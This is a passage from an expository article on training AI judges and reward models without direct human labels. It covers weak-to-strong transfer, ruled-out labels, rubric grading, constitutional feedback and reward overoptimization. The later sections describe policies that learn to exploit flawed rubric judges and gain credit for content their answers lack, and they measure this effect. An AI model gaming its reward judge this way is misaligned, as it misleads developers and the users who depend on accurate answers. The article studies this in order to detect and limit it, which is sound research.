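where the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on true labels. With a teacher at 60 per cent, a student at 70 and a ceiling of 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

Le and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained a teacher on half of the training set, using the true labels. The teacher then estimated the probability that the first answer was better for every pair in the other half, and the student learned from those probabilities. The Llama teachers had 1 billion parameters and the Qwen teachers 1.7 billion,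 while the students in both families had 8 billion. They tested each student on its own dataset's test set and on the test sets of the other two datasets in its category. Neither the student nor its teacher had trained on any data from those other two datasets.

The datasets share labels but differ in answer length and in the source of their preferences. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, while Anthropic's come from people.

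Le and colleagues define three measures of transfer:

- *Raw gain* is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source.
- *Out-of-distribution gain* is the same difference on a target dataset.
- *Net transfer score* is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost on the source relative to the teacher.

For example, one Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 71.9 per cent on that dataset, while its teacher scored 74.0, a raw gain of −2.1 points. The student beat its teacher by 8.1 points on Anthropic Helpful, so its net transfer score was 5.9.

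The paper avoids relying on performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the ceiling model's gain over the same teacher, because the ratio can become meaningless when the gap is very small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen teacher scored 87.97 per cent, the ceiling model 88.05 and one student 89.20, so the student recovered 1.23 / 0.08, or 1,537.5 per cent, of the gap. That 0.08-point gap is about one pair in a test set of 1,222, well below the variation between training runs. In another setting, a larger gain of 1.71 points counts as only 32 per cent because the gap was 5.31 points. The student that recovered 1,537.5 per cent did slightly worse than its teacher on Anthropic Harmless.

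| Model family and source | Test set | Teacher | Plain student | ANCHOR student | Strong model, true source labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
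| | UltraFeedback | 67.4 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| | RAIL | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |

*Pairwise accuracy in per cent for three of the twelve combinations of model family and source in Le and colleagues' experiments.*

The plain student beat its teacher on the target in 22 of the 24 pairs of source and target, but some gains did not carry over. The plain Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset and only matched it on RAIL. The bigger problem is that the teachers' accuracy was low, so a student could beat its teacher and still judge poorly. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, but its accuracy there was only 54 per cent.

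Little of this shortfall comes from the weak labels. On average, the plain student scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on the target's own true labels. A strong model trained on the source's true labels scored 5.2 points below that same model, so using the teacher's labels instead lowered the score by only about 1.2 points more. The shortfall with true source labels was much larger for helpfulness (8.4 points on average) than for harmlessness (2.0). This suggests that a developer entering a new domain would recover only a small part of the shortfall by paying for more careful labels in the old one.

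Le and colleagues suspect that training on a single source distorts representations that were useful more widely. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the strong model from before the training. At each step it compares the student's last-layer representation of the answers with the frozen copy's and adds a penalty for the difference:

loss = weak-label loss + λ × (average squared difference between the two representations).

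The weight λ is small (0.0001) because a stronger penalty stopped the student from learning the preferences. Choosing λ by accuracy on a source dataset required no target labels. The extra pass through the frozen copy added about 14 per cent to training time, but the finished judge runs without that pass.

The comparison of ANCHOR with three other methods covers 60 results, five for each of twelve combinations of model family and source: one raw gain and two scores for each of two targets. ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of them. It also cut the part of the shortfall due to weak labels to 0.2 points, so almost all of the remaining shortfall also occurs with true source labels. When Llama judges picked the best of four answers on UltraFeedback, those trained with ANCHOR were right 2.2 points more often than the plain student, averaged over three sources.

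On one pair of datasets, the ANCHOR student did worse than its teacher. Qwen, trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, lost 2.6 points, and changing the penalty's strength or the layer it acts on did not help. Better labels would not have helped either, since the strong model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the small teacher. The failure occurred even though both datasets record which answers people found more helpful, and it did not show in the results on HelpSteer3, where the same student beat its teacher. Weak-to-strong training across domains thus assumes that people would apply the same standard in the target domain as in the source. The developer could have the teacher label target pairs directly, but would then need to know how often those labels are right.

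### From easy problems to hard ones

In some fields, people can judge easy cases reliably but can barely judge hard ones. A developer can then train a judge on the easy cases and use it on the hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* with MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They mainly trained process reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them as judges on levels 4 and 5. In one of the training datasets, people had judged every step of the solutions.

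The first test was choosing among many solutions to the same problem. A common method that needs no judge is majority voting, which picks the most frequent final answer. Sun and colleagues instead used a weighted vote, which adds up the judge's scores for each final answer and picks the one with the highest total. If three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, majority voting picks 12, while the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.3 to 0.4. The weighted vote consistently beat majority voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that the ability to evaluate solutions transfers to harder problems better than the ability to write them.

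Using the judge for training gave weaker results on hard problems. One 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 14.9 per cent of the level 4 and 5 problems. Reinforcement learning on problems of all levels, with the judge as the only source of reward on the hard ones, raised this to 16.0 per cent, about three more problems in a test of 500. Reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, using their known answers and no judge, raised it to 15.3 per cent. With direct preference optimisation, training on easy problems also gave 16.0 per cent, but adding hard problems scored by the judge reduced this to 10.7 per cent, below the model's initial score.

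Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop each run by using accuracy on a validation set that included problems from all five levels. A developer without answers to the hard problems couldn't have done this, and might have stopped at a worse point.

Choosing among solutions had a similar benefit in programming. A judge trained on introductory tasks picked the program it rated highest out of 16 for each harder task. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0 per cent of interview-level tasks when it wrote a single program without a judge, and 10.7 per cent when the judge chose among its programs. On competition tasks, the share rose from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

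All these models are old and weak by today's standards, but more recent work helps show where the approach stops working. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorts questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty bins by how well language models answer them. The further apart the training and test bins are, the less the training helps, whether the training questions are easier or harder than the test questions. These experiments tested models that answer questions, and a judge might do better, as Sun and colleagues found on MATH.

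A change in difficulty may also be easier to generalize across than a change in form. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy cases of a task helped with harder cases under every method except plain imitation of worked solutions. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Hard problems in a new domain will often differ in form too.

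The approach assumes that good steps have the same features in hard solutions as in easy ones. This is plausible in mathematics, because a valid deduction is valid however hard the problem is. One could also train a judge on alloys that weaken within a week, where experiments have settled which explanations were right, and use it on the alloy that takes ten years. This would work if the slow process resembled the fast ones. But if the slow weakening is caused by a mechanism that never shows up within a week, the judge would have learned only from cases where explanations of that kind were wrong.

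### Experts who can only rule answers out

People who can't say which answer is right may still know that a particular one is wrong. A cardiologist can often tell that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgments that an answer is wrong.

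The method needs questions with K possible answers and a specialist for each answer. For every question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary label, while a no rules out one option. Because the choice is random, the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

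Suppose the model being tested has an unknown accuracy A. If the specialist is right, the model's answer can match the ruled-out option only when the model is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. Given that it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist ruled out that very one is 1/(K − 1). The rate of matches is therefore

m = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1) × m.

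With ten options and a match rate of 0.04, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 9 × 0.04, or 0.64. Calculating this doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

Ruled-out labels give a less precise estimate than the same number of ordinary labels. With n ruled-out labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n. In the example above, 1,000 ruled-out labels give a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 1,000 ordinary labels. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many ruled-out ones, or 13.5 times as many in this example. Each ruled-out label is cheaper to obtain, since it takes one yes-or-no answer from someone who knows only one field.

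Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. Suppose one in 100 of the ruled-out options is actually the right answer. A model with an accuracy of 0.64 would then match the ruled-out option at a rate of 0.01 × 0.64 + 0.99 × 0.04, or 0.046, and its estimated accuracy would fall to about 0.59. Selecting specialists at random ensures that the options are drawn evenly, but not that the verdicts are correct. Measuring how often specialists wrongly rule out the right answer requires questions from the target domain with known answers.

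Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from benchmarks with known answers instead of collecting verdicts from specialists, so their experiments test the statistics but not people's reliability. On MMLU-Pro, 300 ruled-out labels gave an average estimate of 77.0 per cent over three runs, close to the 78.0 per cent from the full set of answers, but the standard deviation across runs was 12.5 points. Combining ruled-out and ordinary labels, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, ruled-out labels alone gave an estimate of 10.8 per cent with a standard error of about 16 points, which is too imprecise to be useful.

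The estimate can also guide development. Yin and colleagues ran two programs that search for better ways to organise several calls to a language model, and scored each candidate using ruled-out labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. For each program, they tried scoring by both the raw rate of avoiding ruled-out options and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

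Yin and colleagues suggest using this method for debugging, so it suits the bank's problem with rounding errors. Engineers who each know one component can say that a fault does not come from theirs, even if no one knows its source. The bank could then score a model's diagnoses across many faults, but this score gives only the accuracy of the whole set. A single diagnosis that avoids the ruled-out component may still be wrong, so the labels give only a weak signal about which of two diagnoses to prefer.

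Open-ended work is harder to fit into the scheme, because someone first has to turn it into a list of options that includes the right one. Specialists could perhaps rule out corrosion or fatigue as the reason the alloy weakens. But if both of the model's explanations named the same remaining mechanism and differed in how it works, ruling out the others would not help anyone choose between the two explanations.

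## What developers use in place of human preferences

Borrowing labels from an older domain is mostly a research topic so far, but some large developers already train on hard-to-check work without human preference data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to do this. DeepSeek trains on easily verified tasks with simple rules or test cases. For other tasks, the usual method was a reward model trained on a large amount of human annotation. DeepSeek has replaced such models with a language model that grades the work using rubrics.

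### Rubrics

A developer can pay experts to write the criteria for each prompt, or have a language model write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 criteria and give each a weight. Essential criteria cover critical facts or safety checks and have a weight of 5. Important ones get 3 or 4, optional ones get 1 or 2, and pitfalls (common mistakes) get −1 or −2. One example is a question about finding a stone in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. An essential criterion is naming a certain kind of CT scan as the most sensitive method, and an important one is explaining that it detects stones of varying sizes and compositions.

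A judge then marks the answer against each criterion. The grading prompt in *MetaRubric* (2026) requires a yes or no on every criterion, with specific evidence from the answer, and directs the judge to look for substantive correctness instead of tone, headings or a matching topic. It also defines "met" as the behaviour being present, even if it is bad. Some pitfalls describe an omission ("Does not mention ..."), so a judge that treats "met" as a good mark would reward the wrong answers.

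To calculate the score, again a weighted sum, developers add the weights of the desirable criteria met and the pitfalls avoided, ignoring minus signs, and divide by the total weight. Suppose the rubric for the stone has the two criteria above, with weights of 5 and 3, and a pitfall of −2 for recommending a plain X-ray alone. An answer that names the right scan, explains nothing and avoids the pitfall scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Another answer recommends ultrasound as the most sensitive method but mentions that CT detects stones of all sizes and compositions. It scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an essential criterion as one without which the answer is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this, so the invalid answer still gets half marks. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same prompt, and if the other attempts score below 0.5,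 training will make the ultrasound answer more likely.

The result also depends on which model does the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models from different companies. On medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the panel 92.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 82.9 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, agreed only 61.9 per cent of the time. It gave credit that the panel refused on 37.1 per cent of criteria and refused credit that the panel gave on 1.0 per cent. The panel is itself a substitute for human graders, though its members match human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

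A rubric best measures whether an answer contains the items on its list. In the same paper's experiments, training improved scores on these kinds of criteria while factual correctness, conciseness and overall quality declined. A rubric can also be wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a question about preventive treatment that the evidence cannot answer. A model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability.

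Human preferences can help developers write the list of criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes a rubric for a report on common network failures. The report must describe several types of failure, analyse each one, have a clear structure and keep a professional tone, and it loses points for technical errors. Any competent report on the subject would meet these criteria. A report earns no extra credit for a correct diagnosis that nobody expected, which is a serious gap if the task is research.

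### Rubrics built from past mistakes

Developers can also build a rubric from a model's past errors. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, start with a model's failed solutions to problems with known answers. A language model first shortens each solution to the steps that affected the final answer, then compares it with the correct answer and lists the likely errors. Each error gets a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognising it in new work. For the bank's accounting code, one entry might be "the program rounds each transaction before adding up the total", with the keyword "rounding" and a note to look for rounding inside a loop.

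The finished rubrics have about 250 items per field, too many to check against every solution, so the judge picks the relevant keywords and checks only the items filed under them. If any of those items applies, the judge marks the whole solution wrong.

In software, mathematics and chemical engineering, the rubric helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet catch more wrong solutions and improved overall accuracy by up to 11.6 per cent. However, the model also rejected more correct solutions. A solution can contain a real error that does not affect the final answer, so finding an error does not prove that the answer is wrong.

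Weir and colleagues then used the judge to train a small 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the judge with a plain LLM judge and rewards based on known answers.

| Reward used in reinforcement learning | Mathematics answers correct | Code patches correct | Code patches that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain LLM judge | 10.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| LLM judge with error rubric | 15.2 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
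| Known answers | 16.1 | not tested | not tested |

*Percentages on held-out problems in Weir and colleagues' experiments.*

The mathematics result is impressive, since the rubric gave nearly the same benefit as known answers. The code result is much weaker. With 80 test problems, 2.5 per cent is two correct patches. Each method's figures come from the point in its training run that scored best on these same problems, which probably makes all of them a little too high.

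The rubric for each field came from 200 failed attempts, far fewer than the 1,400 problems used in reinforcement learning. But someone had to know the right answers to identify those failures, and the model had already trained on 1,600 worked solutions. The method can therefore get more use out of a small set of answers in a new field, but it needs some answers to start from. It also covers only the kinds of mistake that models have already made, so a solution that fails in a new way gets full marks.

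### Written principles and AI feedback

Rubrics usually apply to one prompt or one field. Anthropic took a more general approach in 2022 with constitutional AI, which replaces many individual human judgments with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as people's choices would. The model's choices replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and people still provided the labels for helpfulness.

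Developers still use written principles, which are now longer and more detailed. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Weir and colleagues note that the approach can also teach a model specific safety policies. OpenAI did this in its 2024 work on deliberative alignment, where the judge could read the company's policies while scoring answers.

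Principles work well when the developer knows what it wants and can put it in words. But a judge also needs facts to recognise the qualities that the principles favour. The principle "prefer the more accurate explanation" is sensible, for example, but a judge applying it to the two accounts of the ageing alloy still has to work out which one is more accurate.

Developers also can't easily tell which principles will improve a judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek tested this on difficult chat comparisons in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). GPT-4o was right 76.1 per cent of the time without principles and 75.9 per cent with principles it wrote itself. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker open model, improved from 59.1 to 64.0 per cent with its own principles. When the researchers kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8 per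 cent for GPT-4o and 68.0 per cent for Gemma. Good principles can help, but finding them this way requires already knowing the correct verdicts.

### Judges that write their own criteria

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek used this finding to train a judge called DeepSeek-GRM. GRM stands for generative reward model, which writes out its assessment instead of producing only a number. The judge reads a prompt and the competing answers, writes principles that suit them, criticises each answer, and scores each from 1 to 10.

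During reinforcement learning, the judge earns a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer that the dataset labels as best, and −1 otherwise. The judge writes its own criteria, but existing preference data determine which ones training reinforces.

The judge writes different principles each time it runs, so the result can change. The researchers therefore add up the scores from several runs. If one answer gets 7, 4 and 8 in three runs and another gets 6, 7 and 5, the first wins by 19 to 18. They also trained a second model to predict which runs are reliable, and they count only the half it rates highest. If that model rejected the second run here, the first answer would win by 15 to 11.

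| Judge with 27 billion parameters | RewardBench | Human preferences | Checkable correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Standard LLM judge, given the same training data where compatible | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

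*Accuracy in per cent on four benchmarks for reward models. RewardBench and RMB cover a mixture of tasks.*

DeepSeek-GRM had the best average, partly because it writes principles. Without this step, its average for one run fell from 69.9 to 67.5. But the ordinary Bradley-Terry model was better at recognising correct answers to checkable problems, even when DeepSeek-GRM had 32 attempts. The judge with the best average may therefore not be the best choice for a developer who mainly needs to know whether an answer is right.

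### Critics trained on checkable tasks

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trains its critic on problems with known answers and then uses it on problems without them. Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K2* gives mathematics and competitive programming as examples of checkable tasks, and writing a research report as an example of an uncheckable one. For uncheckable tasks, the Kimi K2 model acts as its own critic and compares its answers in pairs, guided by rubrics. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the rubrics favour clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity. They also forbid opening with praise and self-justification, which stops the model from earning a higher score by flattering the user or vouching for its own answer.

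Moonshot first trains the critic on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps updating the critic with K2's attempts at problems where the system can check which attempts succeeded. The hope is that a critic that gets better at spotting bad mathematics will also get better at spotting bad research reports. Moonshot presents this transfer as a benefit but reports no measurement of it. Kimi K2.5, the January 2026 successor, uses generative reward models more widely, including for coding and search agents. These models assess qualities such as the level of detail and appearance of an agent's output, in addition to any correctness checks.

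In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy is also the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust, and that the model needs only a small, varied set of human annotations because it can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. The description doesn't give the number of annotations or compare this arrangement with the reward models it replaced.

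Some skill at judging should transfer between domains, because checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence is useful in a research report as well as a proof, and a model that reasons better should be able to check more. However, a model that judges its own work will tend to miss errors caused by gaps in its knowledge. For example, if it has no information about a slow process that weakens alloys, it may leave that process out of its explanation and then fail to catch the omission.

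There is little direct evidence for transfer. DeepSeek's Liu and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1, a model trained extensively in mathematical and other reasoning, as a judge on 300 RewardBench items. It did worse than a judge about a third of its size that had some training in judging. They concluded that the kind of long reasoning that helps solve problems did not by itself make a much better general judge. Razin and colleagues found that conventional reward models trained only on mathematics were barely better than guessing on chat and code. Neither study tested Moonshot's method, which starts with broad preference data and adds checkable problems. One could test that method directly by training the critic with and without the checkable problems and comparing each version's verdicts on research reports with those of experts.

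How a critic learns to reason may also matter. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges at Meta to reproduce a larger model's scores. The judges that worked best for training a policy had also learned from the larger model's written reasoning; reinforcement learning on the scores alone was not enough. The gap in performance between judges with and without reasoning was much smaller on a fixed test than in training, so a critic's benchmark score is weak evidence of how well it will work as a source of reward.

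### Tests, timers and proof checkers

For some work, a developer can avoid these problems by running the output and measuring the result. Moonshot built training environments from code changes and bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with automated tests. The model earns the reward if its patch passes the tests, although code can pass and still be unusable.

Even a good test may be impractical to use in training. Weir and colleagues left out the known-answer comparison for code because running the tests on every attempt would have taken too many resources. A developer in this position may use an LLM judge during training and save the tests for the final evaluation.

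Speed is another measurable outcome. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on a 2026 Moonshot model, describes the model's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. The model cut the running time of one of DeepSeek's core routines by 55.1 per cent. Developers can measure this with a timer instead of relying on human judgment, but they also need a test to check that the faster version computes the right thing. Such tests usually allow small numerical differences, so the developer has to decide how much precision to give up for speed.

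Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 on a public list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. They produced a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. A mathematician can therefore trust the proof without following the argument or judging how good it is.

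The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement as someone wrote it in Lean. Erdős's original wording allowed trivial answers, so people first had to work out which question he probably meant. Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the trivial version too. It also accepts a correct proof of a minor lemma just as it does one of a famous theorem. A policy rewarded only for accepted proofs could get the maximum reward by proving facts that no one needs, unless people choose the statements or something else judges their importance.

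### Expert comparison on professional work

Most professional work can't be fully checked with a proof or a set of tests. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from September 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations, including writing legal briefs and planning nursing care. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Others in the same occupation compared a model's output with a professional's, without knowing which was which. These comparisons are human preference data, collected in fields that previously had little of it.

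Such comparisons are slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader that predicts the experts' choices. It agreed with them about 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71 per cent of the time. The grader therefore agrees with an expert almost as often as a second expert would, but experts disagree often enough that the verdict on many tasks depends on which professional does the grading.

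An agreement figure also doesn't show whether a grader's errors favour one model. Suppose experts compare 200 pairs of outputs from two models and each model wins 100. A grader that agrees with the experts 66 per cent of the time would get 68 of those pairs wrong. If the errors were split evenly between the models, the result would still be a tie. If they all favoured one model, perhaps because it formats its documents more attractively, that model would win by 168 to 32.

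The testing company Artificial Analysis has since adapted the benchmark into GDPval-AA, which lets models browse the web and run commands on a computer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1309 for Moonshot's model, which was then behind only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64 per cent, whether both models are excellent or both are poor, so a buyer would need other evidence that the work is good enough to use.

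GDPval's original tasks come with full instructions and any necessary files, and the model gets a single attempt. The comparison measures whether a professional prefers the finished document. It doesn't measure how well the model can find out what a client needs, or whether a legal brief would persuade a court.

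## What happens when models are trained against a substitute judge

A grader that agrees with experts almost as often as experts agree with one another can be good enough for comparing finished models. A grader used for training has to meet a higher standard, because its scores change the outputs it judges next.

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that it always puts an answer first if it cites an industry standard that doesn't exist, however bad the answer is. If one answer in 100 does this, two answers picked at random include exactly one such answer about 2 per cent of the time, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is at least 98 per cent. But if a developer uses the judge for best-of-N sampling with 100 answers, the chance that at least one cites an invented standard is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, and the judge will then pick an answer that does. Reinforcement learning makes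 the problem worse, because each reward for citing an invented standard makes the policy more likely to cite another. After enough training, the policy may cite one in every answer. Training has then caused a distribution shift, and the 98 per cent figure no longer applies to the policy's answers.

### The rise and fall of real quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled the pairs on which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score as well. With best-of-N sampling, the large model's score followed a simple curve:

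true reward = d × (a − b × d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model usually writes. The constants a and b differ between small reward models, and the starting model has a reward of zero. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d replacing the second d.

The slope of the best-of-N curve is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. Since d is the square root of the divergence, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N sampling, the peak comes at about 150 answers. With about 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the reward has dropped to 0.75. At d = 4, the reward is back to 0.

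A developer who sees only the smaller model's score would miss this, because that score can keep rising past the peak. Finding the peak requires a and b, and estimating them requires reference judgments of the policy's answers at several values of d, which a new domain lacks. Using a and b from an older domain would mean assuming that the judge errs in the same way in both.

Gao and colleagues worked with conventional reward models. Several 2026 studies test LLM judges, most of them grading against rubrics, and find much the same pattern.

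### Rubric training in medicine and science

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trains a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics.

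The main measure is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge has begun to credit it since the previous check. If newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40 per cent. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. So by the end of the medical run, according to the panel, about two thirds of what the policy seemed to have just learned was absent from its answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

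Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge produced about seven times as many wrongly credited criteria as training with gpt-oss-120b, a larger difference than an ordinary test of the two judges would suggest. Against medical experts' verdicts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 on a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, where 100 is perfect.

The paper sorts 53,447 of these mistakes into three kinds. In 36 per cent, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. For the kidney-stone question, such an answer might name the right scan but omit the explanation that the criterion also requires. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly identical for both judges, which suggests that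 a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. The panel's models may make them too, at a still lower rate.

A more accurate judge also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel of three models graded answers by the rubric and preferred the trained policy's to the starting model's on 85.8 per cent of questions. When the same panel compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the starting model's on 78.4 per cent. Factual correctness fell by 0.85 points and conciseness by 2.91 on a seven-point scale, while completeness rose by 1.07. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and about 9 per cent to checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

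However, the judges in that comparison are instructed to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is sensible in medicine, but it would favour the starting model's shorter answers if the judges applied it too readily. The decline is also only correlated with the rubrics' emphasis, and the paper recommends testing the link by changing the rubrics' weights.

The researchers tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the difference reached its smallest value within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training judge's score was still rising near the end. This method is attractive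 for a new domain because it requires only the policy's own probabilities. But it showed no sign of trouble through the end of the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, even though the rubric-free judges then preferred the starting model. The difference measures how well a policy has absorbed a rubric, which can happen even when the rubric has gaps.

### Two judges and a changing rubric

A cheaper safeguard is to train against one judge and occasionally check the results with a better one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to supply the rewards. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per word, judge the model's answers to questions not used in training.

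On difficult medical questions, the reference score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72 per cent. On science questions, the reference score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues think that a fixed rubric is easier for a policy to exploit. If "well organised" earns credit at every step, the policy can learn one template that satisfies it in every answer. They therefore removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. They still judged all the answers to a given prompt by the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable.

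| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

*Reference judge's scores in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter policy in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.*

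Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did little to raise the best score. A developer with a trustworthy reference judge could get most of the benefit by stopping training when the reference score peaks. The method is most useful to a developer without such a judge, who has to stop at an arbitrary point. But that developer must also choose how many criteria to remove without seeing the reference scores, and removing 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a worse average score late in training than removing none. Even with half the criteria removed, the science model lost 16.4 points after its peak.

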